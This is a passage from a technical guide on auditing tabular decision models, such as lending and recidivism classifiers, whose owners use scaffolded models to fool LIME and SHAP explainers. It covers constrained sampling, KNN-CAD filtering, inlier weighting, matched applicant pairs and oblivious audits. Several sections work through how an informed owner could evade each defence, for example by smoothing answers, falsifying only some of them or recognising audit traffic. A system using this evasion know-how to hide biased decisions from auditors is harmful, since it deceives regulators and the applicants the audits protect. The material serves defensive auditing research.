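Whether the blind spot persists depends on how strongly the columns are correlated. For example, 20 binary columns might form ten pairs whose members always agree in real data. LIME's independent draws make five of these pairs disagree on average. A detector trained to separate rows with no disagreeing pairs from rows with about five can put the boundary at three and make almost no training errors. It will then classify a query with one or two disagreeing pairs as real, and a Hamming constraint with $h=2$ produces such queries.

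An owner who expects CLIME would train a new detector on nearby rows, and it would learn to flag any row with at least one broken pair. Of the 211 rows within distance 2, only 11 keep all the pairs intact: the explained row and the ten that flip both members of one pair. The new detector would catch the other 95%, compared with 99.9% of plain LIME's rows, so the constraint would have helped the auditor very little.

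When a table's columns are only loosely related, the informed owner has a harder time detecting queries, because a row with one altered column may still describe a plausible person. Sampling close to real rows doesn't guarantee plausible queries, though. In the toy table, sampling uniformly within distance 1 of each real application mismatches group and district in half of the queries, the same share as plain LIME. Pooled over all applications, the two methods' queries have the same distribution, at a total variation distance of 0.4 from the real population. The coefficients for $(1,1,0)$ improve only because the same rows are now used for different explanations.

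Integrity constraints would help here because a formula can require both a small distance and intact pairs. In the 20-column example, it would allow only the 11 realistic rows. But as with other overly strict samplers, the explanation then cannot show which member of a pair the model uses.

### Bins and frozen features

CLIME uses LIME's bins, which weaken both kinds of constraint. If one age bin runs from 33 to 39, the formula cannot express "younger than 35" exactly, so it must either allow 38-year-old students or forbid 34-year-old ones.

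The random choice of a number within each bin is a bigger problem. If the formula places one population share between 0.5 and 0.6 and its complement between 0.4 and 0.5, CLIME still draws the two numbers separately. Their sum can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, which usually lets the lender's detector recognize the query. The auditor's limit on Hamming distance restricts only changes of bin, while the detector uses the numbers themselves. In Communities and Crime, a query at a Hamming distance of zero, with every bin unchanged, can still differ from the explained community in all 100 numbers.

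Shrotri and colleagues mention richer constraint languages such as SMT, which adds arithmetic to Boolean logic and could express the rule that two shares sum to 1. They expect to use these languages once sampling methods for them mature.

Constraints can also prevent the sensitive feature from varying, even if no rule fixes it directly. Suppose a census table has a rule that husbands are male, and the auditor explains a decision about a husband using $h=1$, which allows only one change to his row. Changing only his sex breaks the rule, and changing his relationship status as well exceeds the limit. No allowed query changes his sex, so its coefficient is zero however the model uses it. At $h=2$, some allowed queries change his sex, but they all change his relationship status too.

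An auditor can test for this before sending any queries by adding the condition "sex differs from the explained row" to the formula and using a solver to check whether any solution remains. Counting the solutions with and without that condition also shows what share of the queries will carry information about the sensitive feature. If that share is one in a thousand, a sample of 546 will probably contain no such queries.

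### Later work on constrained explanations

No published follow-up appears to test constrained LIME against a detector trained on constrained LIME's queries. Such work is harder to find because unrelated methods are also called CLIME. *CLIME* (Roberts, Elahi and Chandrashekar, 2023) presents a "completeness-constrained" LIME, and *Collective LIME* (Romero Morales, 2025) uses the same abbreviation.

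Related research has focused on guarantees and speed. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, 2024) presents a method that computes explanations from samples labelled by the black box, with probabilistic guarantees similar to CLIME's fidelity bound. The method outperformed Anchors, an explainer by the inventors of LIME. Such a guarantee concerns how well an explanation matches the answers in the sample, so on its own it protects against falsified answers no better than CLIME's certificate does.

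Better samplers would at least allow auditors to write longer formulas. Even deciding whether a Boolean formula has any solution is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every formula, though modern solvers handle many large ones well. Zeyen's doctoral thesis, *Scaling up Uniform Random Sampling* (2025), is about drawing solutions uniformly from formulas that describe very large search spaces.

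## Filtering out answers that contradict real behaviour

An auditor can also leave the explainer's queries unchanged and check the model's answers instead. A scaffolded model uses one rule for real cases and another for queries, so its answer on a query may contradict its answers on similar real cases. For example, a lending model that rejects every real applicant from one group might approve a query describing a nearly identical person.

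Carmichael and Scheirer's method, KNN-CAD (k-nearest-neighbours conditional anomaly detection), scores each answer for contradictions with the model's real behaviour. CAD-Detect uses the scores to assess whether the model is built to deceive the auditor, and CAD-Defend discards suspicious queries before LIME or SHAP fits its explanation.

"Conditional" means that the method judges the answer $y$ given the row $x$. It treats the pair as an anomaly if $P(y\mid x)\le\tau$, where $\tau$ is a low threshold. Even a bizarre row passes if the model's answer is what one would expect from its behaviour on real rows.

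The auditor needs the model's yes-or-no decision on any row and a set of *comparison rows*, which are real rows that show how the model normally behaves. The auditor doesn't need probabilities, the type of model or the owner's training data. Carmichael and Scheirer assume that the auditor collects the comparison rows independently, because an owner who recognises those rows can give innocent answers to them too, leaving the filter no contradiction to find. As with Cohort Shapley, a trustworthy log of past decisions would be safer than fresh answers.

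### How KNN-CAD scores an answer

1. The auditor rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, sends the comparison rows to the model and records its answers.
2. For each query, KNN-CAD finds the $k$ nearest comparison rows. The experiments use $k=15$ and add up the absolute differences across columns to get the distance.
3. It splits these neighbours into those on which the model gave the same answer as on the query and those on which it gave the opposite answer.
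4. It summarises the distances in each group by one number, such as the mean or the maximum, which gives $d_{\text{same}}$ and $d_{\text{opp}}$. An empty group counts as infinitely far away.
5. It computes the score

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{opp}}}{d_{\text{opp}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

If all the neighbours share the query's answer, the score is 1. If none do, it is 0.

Suppose $k=5$ and the neighbours lie at distances of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2 from the query. The lender refuses all but the one at 0.9. The score depends on the lender's answer to the query and on the summary the auditor chose in step 4.

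| Summary | Distance to refused neighbours | Distance to approved neighbour | Score if the lender approves the query | Score if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| mean | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| minimum | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Approval should look suspicious because the lender refuses four of the five neighbours. The mean and the minimum give approval the lower score, but the maximum gives it the higher one. The larger group is more likely to contain the farthest neighbour, so the maximum makes that group look more distant. In a mixed neighbourhood, the maximum therefore tends to favour the less common answer.

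Carmichael and Scheirer nevertheless used the maximum in their main experiments. With that setting, most of the useful information must come from neighbourhoods where all 15 answers agree.

### CAD-Detect: is the model deceiving the auditor?

CAD-Detect sets aside some of the comparison rows (10% in the experiments) and runs the explainer on them. It then uses the remaining rows to score both the held-out real rows and the explainer's queries. For each of the two sets it plots the share of scores at or below each value, and measures the area under the curve. The test statistic is

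$$\Delta=a_{\text{queries}}-a_{\text{real}}$$

and CAD-Detect reports deception if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\tau_{\text{global}}$.

A row with score $s$ raises the curve between $s$ and 1, so it adds $1-s$ to the area before averaging. The area under the curve from 0 to 1 is therefore 1 minus the mean score, and $\Delta$ is the mean score on real rows minus the mean score on queries. A large $\Delta$ means that the model contradicts itself more on queries than on real rows.

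Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on COMPAS, German Credit and Communities and Crime. Their non-deceptive models apply the biased rule to every row. Where the table gives two values of $\Delta$, they are for scaffolded models with one decoy and with two decoys.

| | LIME, open | LIME, scaffolded | SHAP, open | SHAP, scaffolded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 / 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 / 0.25 |
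| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 / 0.12 |

They report that a threshold between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME, or between 0.00 and 0.12 for SHAP, catches every scaffolded model without a false alarm. The SHAP result is convincing for the cases tested, because the gap of 0.12 is much larger than the difference between repeated runs, which is only about 0.01.

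For LIME, the margin is too small to rely on. The open COMPAS model scores 0.11 and the scaffolded Communities and Crime models score 0.12, each with a standard deviation of about 0.01 over ten runs. If the variation is roughly normal, a threshold of 0.115 would raise a false alarm on the open model in about three runs out of ten, and miss the deception on Communities and Crime equally often. An auditor would also have to choose the threshold without knowing the results, while the range between these scores comes from the experiments themselves.

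There were no false alarms, but the tests included only three non-deceptive models per explainer, all of them one-line rules. Even if none of the three ever triggered a false alarm, the true proportion of such models that do could be as high as 63% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

CAD-Detect needs few queries and little data, though. On COMPAS its result became stable at about 1,000 queries, and KNN-CAD's scores were almost as good when it used only 10% of the data.

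### CAD-Defend: discarding suspect queries

CAD-Defend scores each query and drops any that score at or below a cut-off. It then generates replacements and filters them the same way until the explainer has its usual number of queries.

KNN-CAD can set the cut-off from the comparison rows, for instance at the score that 10% of them fall below. The published settings for CAD-Defend instead use a fixed cut-off of 0.75. A query scores above 0.75 only if its neighbours with the opposite answer are more than three times as far away as those with the same answer. The query in the five-neighbour example fails this test with every summary, whichever answer the lender gives. The filter therefore mostly keeps queries whose neighbours all match the model's answer.

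The next table shows how well the explanations recovered, measured by the rank correlation between the explainer's ranking and an ideal one. The ideal ranking puts the feature the biased rule uses first and ties all the others. Because of the ties, even a perfect explanation scores well below 1, so the values are only meaningful when compared with each other.

| | Open, unfiltered | Open, filtered | Scaffolded, unfiltered | Scaffolded, filtered |
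|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| LIME, German Credit | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.31 |
| SHAP, COMPAS | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.28 / 0.26 |
| SHAP, German Credit | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.30 |

On COMPAS and German Credit, filtering brings the rankings back to roughly what they were for the open model. Carmichael and Scheirer's plots of the three top-ranked features show race returning to the top three on COMPAS with both explainers. The last row is harder to interpret because standard SHAP scores 0.08 on the open model and 0.07 on the scaffolded ones, so the score hardly changes under the deception that the filter is supposed to undo.

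Filtering can also damage a correct explanation. For the open Communities and Crime model, LIME's score falls from 0.21 to 0.16.

A further measure compares the attributions themselves by averaging the squared differences between the unfiltered explanation of the open model and the filtered explanation of the scaffolded one. Carmichael and Scheirer take the results, which range from 0.00 to 0.05, as evidence of very little disagreement, but the average can be near zero even when the filtering fails completely. In the COMPAS row where LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42, the deception moved this to 0 and gave the decoy 0.42. The squared differences for that complete reversal average only 0.039 over nine features, and 0.0035 over 100 features, which rounds to 0.00.

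Every figure is for an uninformed attacker.

### Why a single decoy is harder to remove

Filtering out answers that contradict real behaviour keeps the false answers that match it by chance. Suppose a lender decides every real case by group membership $G$ and answers every query with a coin flip $U$. Suppose also that the answer $G$ would have given can be inferred from each query's neighbours. The filter drops the queries where $U\neq G$. In the remaining queries, $U$ and $G$ both equal the output, so a ridge fit gives each a coefficient of 0.5. The filter therefore raises the coefficient of $G$ from zero to match that of $U$, but cannot raise it above that of $U$.

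In a real table, the sensitive feature may not even tie with the decoy, because the neighbours reflect the sensitive feature imperfectly while the decoy still predicts every remaining answer.

Using two decoys jointly makes the owner's position worse. If the innocuous rule refuses when exactly one of two coins shows 1, then after filtering, $G$ always predicts the output and neither coin alone does. The fit gives $G$ a coefficient of 1 and each coin a coefficient of 0.

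The Communities and Crime results fit this pattern. The filtered scores are 0.20 for LIME and 0.19 for SHAP with one decoy, and 0.31 and 0.30 with two. Carmichael and Scheirer note that, for LIME with one decoy, filtering made the sensitive feature rank second more often, but not first. On COMPAS the rankings recovered about as well with one decoy as with two, so this cannot be the whole explanation. LIME's coefficients on COMPAS still differed more from the originals with one decoy (0.05) than with two (0.00).

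The same coincidences affect the scores of individual queries. Carmichael and Scheirer grade these scores against the lender's own detector, on a scale where scoring every row 0.5 would get 0.75. On German Credit with a scaffolded model, KNN-CAD got 0.70 for LIME and 0.61 for SHAP. CAD-Detect still works on that table because it compares averages over many rows, but an auditor shouldn't treat a low score on one query as proof of a false answer.

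### Number of neighbours and other settings

Carmichael and Scheirer varied the settings of KNN-CAD on Communities and Crime and measured the margin, the difference in $\Delta$ between a scaffolded and an open model. Small values of $k$ gave the largest margins, and as $k$ grew, $\Delta$ fell for both kinds of model. The choice of distance had little effect.

The minimum was the best summary overall. It compares the nearest neighbour that has the same answer with the nearest that has the opposite answer, so it avoids the problem in the five-neighbour example. However, it began to fail for SHAP with more than 50 neighbours in one combination of distance and data split. The margin for SHAP was generally about five times the margin for LIME.

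This analysis covers detection. It doesn't vary the 0.75 cut-off in CAD-Defend, although it determines which queries affect the explanation. Before relying on the filter, an auditor should at least run it with several cut-offs and count how many queries pass each one.

### Sparse regions and small groups

The score depends on the ratio of two distances, so multiplying every distance by 100 leaves it unchanged. A query far from all real applicants therefore gets a perfect score if its 15 distant neighbours happen to share its answer. Those neighbours are weak evidence of how the model would treat a real person like the one in the query.

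Small groups have the opposite problem. A protected group that makes up 2% of a file of 617 comparison rows has 12 members, so any query that describes a member has at least three neighbours from outside the group. An openly biased model answers differently on those three, so the neighbourhood is never unanimous. The filter will therefore usually discard the query, and with it a truthful answer about someone the audit is meant to protect.

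### Honest models with sharp boundaries

Even an honest model can give similar applicants different answers when they are near the line between approval and refusal. CAD-Detect corrects for this by subtracting the scores on real rows, but this works only if queries and real rows are equally likely to fall near the line.

Suppose applicants form two clusters, one that the lender approves and one that it refuses, with few people in between. Real rows score close to 1. If 30% of LIME's queries fall between the clusters and score 0.5 on average, while the rest score 1, then $\Delta=0.3\times0.5=0.15$. That exceeds the threshold for LIME even though the lender has done nothing deceptive. The same effect probably explains why the open models in the experiments scored between 0.07 and 0.11 with LIME.

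An alarm can also have an innocent cause even when the model really does treat queries differently. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that an owner might design a model this way to protect privacy or to stop competitors from copying it through its answers.

### Too few queries left

Wide tables make unanimity rare. Imagine a rule that depends on one column out of 100, where the other 99 say nothing about that column. The neighbours' answers are then practically random. If the model refuses half of all applicants, the chance that all 15 neighbours share the query's answer is 1 in 32,768. If it refuses 10%, an approved query has 15 approved neighbours about 21% of the time, and a refused query practically never has 15 refused ones. The surviving queries are then almost all approvals, which leaves LIME nothing to explain. (Correlated columns make real tables less extreme.)

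Replacing the lost queries can be slow. If 2% survive the filter, LIME needs about 250,000 queries to keep its usual 5,000 for a single explanation, which takes almost three days at one query per second. It takes even longer if the auditor limits the query rate so that the owner doesn't notice the audit, as Carmichael and Scheirer recommend. They also suggest mixing the queries for different applicants.

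For SHAP, generating more queries may not help. With seven features and the 20 reference rows used in these experiments, partial coalitions yield only 2,520 splices, and a second round would reproduce them. The auditor can stop early or lower the cut-off, as Carmichael and Scheirer suggest for long-running cases. But stopping early leaves some coalitions with few or no answers, and lowering the cut-off readmits suspect answers.

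### Deception without a contradiction

KNN-CAD works only if the model's answers change abruptly between real rows and queries. The model's owner can smooth this change by also giving innocuous answers to unusual real applicants, who are the nearest neighbours of many queries.

The toy lender already does this, since it returns the coin $U$ whenever group $G$ and district $D$ disagree, for real applicants as well as for queries. In a file of 1,000 applications, each of the four possible rows with $G\neq D$ appears about 25 times, so every such query has 15 exact copies among the comparison rows, all with the same answer. Every score is therefore 1 and $\Delta$ is 0. CAD-Defend removes nothing, and LIME's three-way tie remains.

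An owner could also falsify only some of the answers, a case that Carmichael and Scheirer leave out. Because $\Delta$ is a difference between averages, falsifying a random half of them should shift it about half as far. For LIME on Communities and Crime, $\Delta$ would rise from 0.09 to 0.105, which is below the proposed threshold. With SHAP, it would rise from 0.00 to about 0.065, which would still exceed a low threshold. The explanation would be less distorted too, but nobody seems to have measured whether falsifying fewer answers makes the deception ineffective before it makes it undetectable.

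### Down-weighting implausible queries

A filter uses a threshold to decide whether to keep or drop each query. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, argue against such thresholds because they are hard to tune and treat all queries above the threshold alike. They instead multiply the model's output for each query by an *inlier score* between 0 and 1, which approximates the probability that the query comes from the original data. For LIME, the linear fit then uses $s_j\,f(z_j)$ in place of $f(z_j)$, where $s_j$ is the inlier score of query $z_j$.

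Unlike KNN-CAD, this score does not use the model's answer, so a false answer to a plausible query keeps its full influence, and even a truthful answer to an implausible query loses most of its influence.

Multiplying the output also differs from giving a query less weight in the fit. For the toy lender, suppose rows with $G=D$ have an inlier score of 1 and rows with $G\neq D$ have a score of 0.1. A linear fit over the eight combinations then gives the following coefficients for $G$, $D$ and $U$.

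| Use of the inlier score | Openly biased model | Scaffolded model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| multiplies the output | 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.05 |
| multiplies the weight in the fit | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.09 |

Both versions suppress the decoy. But scaling the output by the score turns a refusal on an implausible row into something close to an approval, so the district gets an attribution of 0.45 even though the model never uses it. Auditors of tabular models would do better to include the score in LIME's weights.

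Qiu and colleagues say that their framework also applies to tables and text, but they developed and tested it on images. Their score compares an image's features with those of known classes, and is scaled so that the original image scores 1 and a completely grey one scores 0. A loan application has no obvious equivalent of a grey image. Training the scorer for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took about 144 hours on four graphics processors. The experiments used ordinary image classifiers, so they tested the quality of explanations, not resistance to a scaffolded model.

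### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value, also leaves the queries unchanged. Chauhan and colleagues describe testing several combinations but report results only for this product, which they call BASIC SHLIME. They rejected a weighted average because it would lose information where the two explainers disagree. Against detectors with F1 scores below about 0.75, BASIC SHLIME's accuracy on COMPAS stayed above 0.8.

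For an audit, however, multiplying the LIME and SHAP values does the most harm when the two disagree. In the COMPAS example where the deception brought LIME's coefficient for race down to 0.0, the product for race is zero whatever the SHAP value is. Models built to deceive LIME failed to deceive SHAP, so an auditor who read the two explanations separately could still see race in SHAP's. If the auditor sees only the product, an owner can hide the model's use of race by completely fooling just one of the two explainers.

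When LIME gives every feature the same value, multiplying SHAP's values by LIME's adds no information. For the toy lender's scaffolded model and the application $(1,1,1)$, LIME gives 0.5 to every feature and SHAP gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The products are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, in the same proportions as SHAP's values.

The attacker in these tests was uninformed. Chauhan and colleagues expect each way of combining the explainers to need its own detector, but an owner could start with a single detector trained on both explainers' queries.

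## Testing a defended explainer and knowing what the test misses

Most of the evidence for these defences comes from the same three tables, so an auditor with a different table has to measure how well a defence works on it. The auditor can do most of this testing on their computer, using models they build, without sending anything to the owner.

1. Choose a defence that suits the data, the sensitive feature and the query budget.
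2. Train detectors to separate the defended explainer's queries from real rows.
3. Build scaffolded models with a known bias and count how often the explainer exposes them.
4. Explain honest models and models that use a proxy, and count the false alarms.
5. Audit the owner's model and compare the explanations with direct checks on real applicants.

### Choosing a defence

Trustworthy rows matter most because the generators, filters and SHAP variants all learn from real rows what a plausible row looks like. If the only rows come from the owner, the auditor should find another source before comparing methods. Logical constraints need less data, but Carmichael and Scheirer point out that an expert has to write them by hand and that the data must be discrete.

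| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 25 columns, LIME | gLIME with a tree ensemble | detection can collapse if the owner discriminates against fewer people |
| Up to about 25 columns, Shapley values | IME or gIME | needs many samples |
| Numeric sensitive feature, many reference rows | Neighbourhood SHAP at several bandwidths | needs unscaled values as well as shares |
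| Binary sensitive feature, SHAP | conditional SHAP alongside standard SHAP | conditional values also credit proxies |
| Trustworthy log of decisions, few or no queries | Cohort Shapley | cohorts shrink to one person in wide tables |
| Known strict rules between columns | constrained LIME | no published test against an informed attacker |
| About 100 columns | KNN-CAD's filter, plus direct checks | no published test against an informed attacker |

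The last row shows the weakest result. On Communities and Crime, the best generator reached a top-1 rate of 26% against an informed attacker. An auditor working with data with that many columns should put most of their effort into logs and matched applicants.

The query budget can rule out a method that otherwise looks suitable. With LIME's default of 5,000 queries per explanation, 200 explanations take a million queries, or almost 12 days at one per second. KernelSHAP with seven columns and ten reference rows needs 252,000 queries for the same 200 explanations, or about three days. Cohort Shapley needs one answer per real row, however many explanations the auditor wants.

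### Can a detector recognise the queries?

The auditor generates defended queries for a representative sample of applicants, adds real rows and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. All the queries about one applicant should go into the same set, either training or test. They share values copied from that applicant, so if they were split across both sets, the classifier could memorise those values and look better than it is.

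Suppose the detector flags 40% of the held-out queries and 20% of the held-out real rows. Its balanced accuracy is $\tfrac12(0.40+0.80)=0.60$, so the total variation distance between queries and real rows is at least $2\times0.60-1=0.2$. An owner with this detector could apply the biased rule to 80% of real applicants and a harmless rule to 40% of the queries. With 500 held-out rows of each kind, the 95% interval for this lower bound is about 0.14 to 0.26.

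This figure is a minimum for the distance, because a better detector may exist. For example, a generator might draw two population shares without making them add up to 1. A detector that examines one column at a time may then do no better than guessing, while one that adds the two columns catches almost every query.

The auditor should therefore try several kinds of detector and give them sums, differences and ratios of columns as extra inputs. Two controls help to interpret a low score:

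- The same detectors should easily recognise the queries of standard LIME. If a detector fails here, its failure on the defended queries means little.
- Two random halves of the real data should give about 0.50. A higher score points to a mistake in the set-up, such as a column that records the order of the rows.

A low score can also mean that the queries are near-copies of the explained applicants, so the auditor should check that the sensitive feature still varies across the queries.

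### Planting models with a known bias

Next, the auditor builds scaffolded models for an uninformed and an informed attacker and tries to expose the models. The auditor should train the informed attacker's detector on the queries the defended explainer would send after any pruning, filtering or constraints. Testing only the uninformed attacker can be misleading. On German Credit, for example, CTGAN-LIME's top-1 rate fell by more than half once the attacker had the generator.

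An evaluation should report each detection rate alongside the share of real applicants judged by the biased rule, because a defence can limit discrimination without exposing it.

The auditor should also run the defended explainer on the same biased model without its disguise, because a low detection rate on the scaffolded model doesn't by itself show that the defence failed. Consider a lender that scores applicants on income and savings and deducts a few points from members of one group. The deduction changes the decision only for people near the cut-off, perhaps 6% of applicants, so even a faithful explainer will rarely rank group membership first. If group membership ranks first in 20% of explanations for the undisguised model and 18% for the scaffolded one, the disguise has little effect on the defended explainer.

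One planted model tests only one way of hiding one bias. A better set of models would go beyond the one-line rules of the published tests by mixing the sensitive feature with legitimate ones, making the protected group small, using a decoy correlated with the sensitive feature, and varying the number of decoys. The model's owner chooses how to hide the bias, so the lowest detection rate is more relevant than the average. The lowest of many noisy rates will be somewhat too low, but underestimating detection is safer than overestimating it.

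### Reading a detection rate

Suppose the explainer ranks the sensitive feature first in 120 of 200 explanations. The 95% interval is

$$0.60\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{200}}\approx0.60\pm0.07$$

or about 53% to 67%. If another defence scores 65% on a similar sample, the auditor has no good reason to prefer it. If the explainer never ranks the feature first in 200 explanations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

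This arithmetic is valid only if the explanations are independent, and they aren't for standard LIME and some versions of gLIME. It is better to rebuild the model 20 times with freshly trained detectors and look at how much the results vary.

A top-k rate also depends on the number of features $M$, because a random ranking puts any given feature in the top $k$ with probability $k/M$. Saito and colleagues used a nine-feature version of German Credit, where the chance rate for the top five is 56%. The 65.0% they measured against the informed attacker is therefore only a little better than chance. In the 25-feature version that Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja used, the chance rate would be 20%, and 65% would be a strong result.

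Splitting one categorical feature into several binary columns distorts this comparison, because it changes $M$ and gives the sensitive feature several places in the ranking. With SHAP, the auditor can add up the attributions of those columns before ranking.

### Honest models and models that use a proxy

Chance is too lenient a baseline, because correlated columns can raise the sensitive feature's rank even if the model ignores it. The auditor can measure this effect by training ordinary models without the sensitive feature or its closest proxies and explaining them the same way. The auditor should also train models that use a proxy but not the sensitive feature itself.

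Suppose the sensitive feature ranks first in 60% of explanations for the scaffolded models, 10% for the honest ones and 35% for those that use a proxy. The auditor raises an alarm if the feature ranks first in at least 15 of 50 explanations. If the explanations are independent, this rule almost always catches the scaffolded models, and it flags an honest model less than once in 10,000 audits. It also flags about 81% of the models that use a proxy. Whether those are false alarms depends on whether the audit is meant to check which columns the model uses or which people it refuses.

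Honest models differ from each other, so the number of models tested matters more than the number of explanations. If none of ten honest models triggers an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be 26%. It takes 59 models without an alarm to show that the rate is below 5%. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests, for a different test, that an auditor with enough resources could train a set of models on the owner's task to decide how much disagreement with known labels to tolerate.

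The choice of threshold depends partly on how the result will be used. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) notes the parallel between audits and hypothesis tests, including the burden of proof and the trade-off between false positives and false negatives. A regulator that has to prove discrimination in court needs a very low false-positive rate, while one that is deciding which lender to inspect next can accept a higher one.

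### Matched pairs of applicants

The most direct check is to look for two inputs that agree on every legitimate feature but get different decisions, which doesn't require an explainer. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, call these an *incoherent pair*. If the model always gives the same decision for the same row, one such pair proves that it uses a forbidden feature. Every model that uses a forbidden feature has at least one incoherent pair among all possible inputs, but finding it may require an exhaustive search, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the model uses no forbidden feature.

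The scaffolded toy lender has such pairs among its real applicants. It refuses $(G,D,U)=(1,1,0)$ because group and district agree, so it returns the group. It approves $(0,1,0)$ because they disagree, so it returns the coin. The two applicants share a district and a coin flip, so only group membership can account for the difference. A file of 1,000 applications has about 225 of the refused kind and 25 of the approved kind. LIME and SHAP could only report a tie between group and district. The pair $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$ shows that the district matters too. If district were a perfect proxy for group, no real applicants would differ in group while sharing a district and a coin flip.

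Le Merrer and Trédan looked for incoherent pairs in 30 neural networks trained on German Credit. They gave real applicants the forbidden values of other applicants and counted how often the decision changed. Swapping only the column for sex and marital status changed 0.27% of decisions on average. Swapping all four forbidden features (employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner) changed 4.25%.

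If each swap has an independent probability $p$ of changing the decision, the number needed to find at least one change with 99% confidence is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}$$

which gives 107 swaps for all four features and about 1,700 for sex and marital status. The paper reports 160 and 2,555 for 99% confidence, but those numbers match a confidence of 99.9%. Either way, the check is much cheaper than a million LIME queries.

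A swapped row is still an artificial query, so a scaffolded model may recognise it. Comparing two real applicants avoids this problem, but exact matches are rare in tables with many columns. The auditor can instead use close matches and test whether the differing decisions tend to favour one group. Suppose the decisions differ in 60 of 400 matched pairs, and the lender refused the group member in 42 of those and the other applicant in 18. If group membership made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. However, the paired applicants may also differ in something the auditor didn't match, and that could explain the split.

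If matched pairs show a clear difference and the explanations don't, the auditor should suspect that the owner has deceived the explainer. If the explanations attribute the model's output to the sensitive feature but the pairs show no difference, correlated columns are a likely cause, though having too few pairs could produce the same result.

Le Merrer and Trédan also prove that a user who gets one decision and one explanation from a remote service can't tell whether the explanation is true. In a LIME or SHAP audit, the auditor computes the explanation, but the model's owner still supplies the outputs used to compute it. The auditor can guard against deception by comparing many decisions, preferably ones the owner made before the audit.

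### When the owner influences the data

Realistic queries protect the audit only if the owner's model has no information beyond each row's contents and the owner has no influence over the auditor's data. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, found that a biased choice of SHAP's reference rows can make a sensitive feature look less important without changing the model or alerting the auditor. The auditor needs independent data because rows the owner selects can be biased and still pass checks for obvious irregularities.

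The auditor's data should also be private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the owner knows what the auditor will check the answers against, the owner can always appear both fair and honest. A public benchmark is therefore a poor basis for an audit, even though the owner had no part in making it.

Auditing with private labels also misses some unfairness. In the same paper's experiments, honest models disagreed with the true labels on roughly 10–20% of rows, so the auditor has to tolerate about that much disagreement, and an owner can use it to hide some unfairness. On Minnesota census data, where the task was to predict who had a job, some unfairness remained hidden even with 5,000 labelled rows. Lending is even harder to audit this way, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

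### When the owner recognises the audit

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) write in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that audits in regulatory settings are usually declared or easy to detect. They cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, and repeatedly ran those searches itself to delete what the regulators would find. A model owner who recognises an audit by its timing or traffic doesn't need a detector for unusual rows.

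One safeguard is to mix the audit queries into ordinary traffic, at an ordinary rate and from many accounts. Le Merrer and Trédan warn that a service can limit or ban users who send many queries, so the auditor may need a legal right to test without announcing it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that current practice requires regulators to give advance notice. They also point out that the owner can change the model right after a one-time audit, which is a reason to repeat audits at unpredictable times.

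The auditor can also keep the audited rows secret from the model's owner. In Godinot and colleagues' protocol, the owner first answers a large file of candidate rows and commits to those answers. The auditor then reads a random selection of the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing which ones were read. The protocol measures the gap between two groups' approval rates, but the file could presumably also hold an explainer's queries about many applicants, and the auditor would read the answers for only some of them.

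In an ordinary audit of 400 rows, half from each group, an owner whose gap exceeds the permitted limit by 0.01 can hide the excess by changing two answers. Suppose the 400 rows are instead a secret selection from 2,000. To pass with a probability of at least $1-\delta=95\%$, it is enough for the owner to change

$$m=\Bigl(0.01+\sqrt{\tfrac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\Bigr)N_{\min}=(0.01+0.209)\times1{,}000\approx220$$

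answers, where $n_{\min}=200$ and $N_{\min}=1{,}000$ are the sizes of the smaller group in the selection and in the file.

The auditor catches these changes with *check rows*, whose correct answers are known from another source. Suppose the owner changes $m$ of the $N$ answers and fails to recognise each of the $k$ check rows with probability $q$. The auditor then catches at least one change with probability $1-(1-qm/N)^k$. The table uses $q=0.8$.

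| | Answers changed | 5 check rows | 50 check rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known audit rows | 2 of 400 | 2% | 18% |
| Secret audit rows | 220 of 2,000 | 37% | 99% |

The improvement depends on how cautious the owner is. The formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass 95% of the time, but fewer might also be enough. An owner who accepts roughly even odds of passing needs only about ten changes, or 0.5% of the file. That is the same share as two in 400, and the check rows then work no better than before. Small groups also weaken the protocol, because closing the gap takes fewer changes.

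Keeping the rows secret doesn't hide the audit itself, so the owner could answer the entire file with an innocuous model. Check rows can also detect this. If half the answers differ from those real applicants get, five check rows reveal it 92% of the time. The queries still have to be realistic, because a scaffolded model can separate unrealistic rows from realistic ones even in a secret file.

### When the owner changes answers regardless of the row

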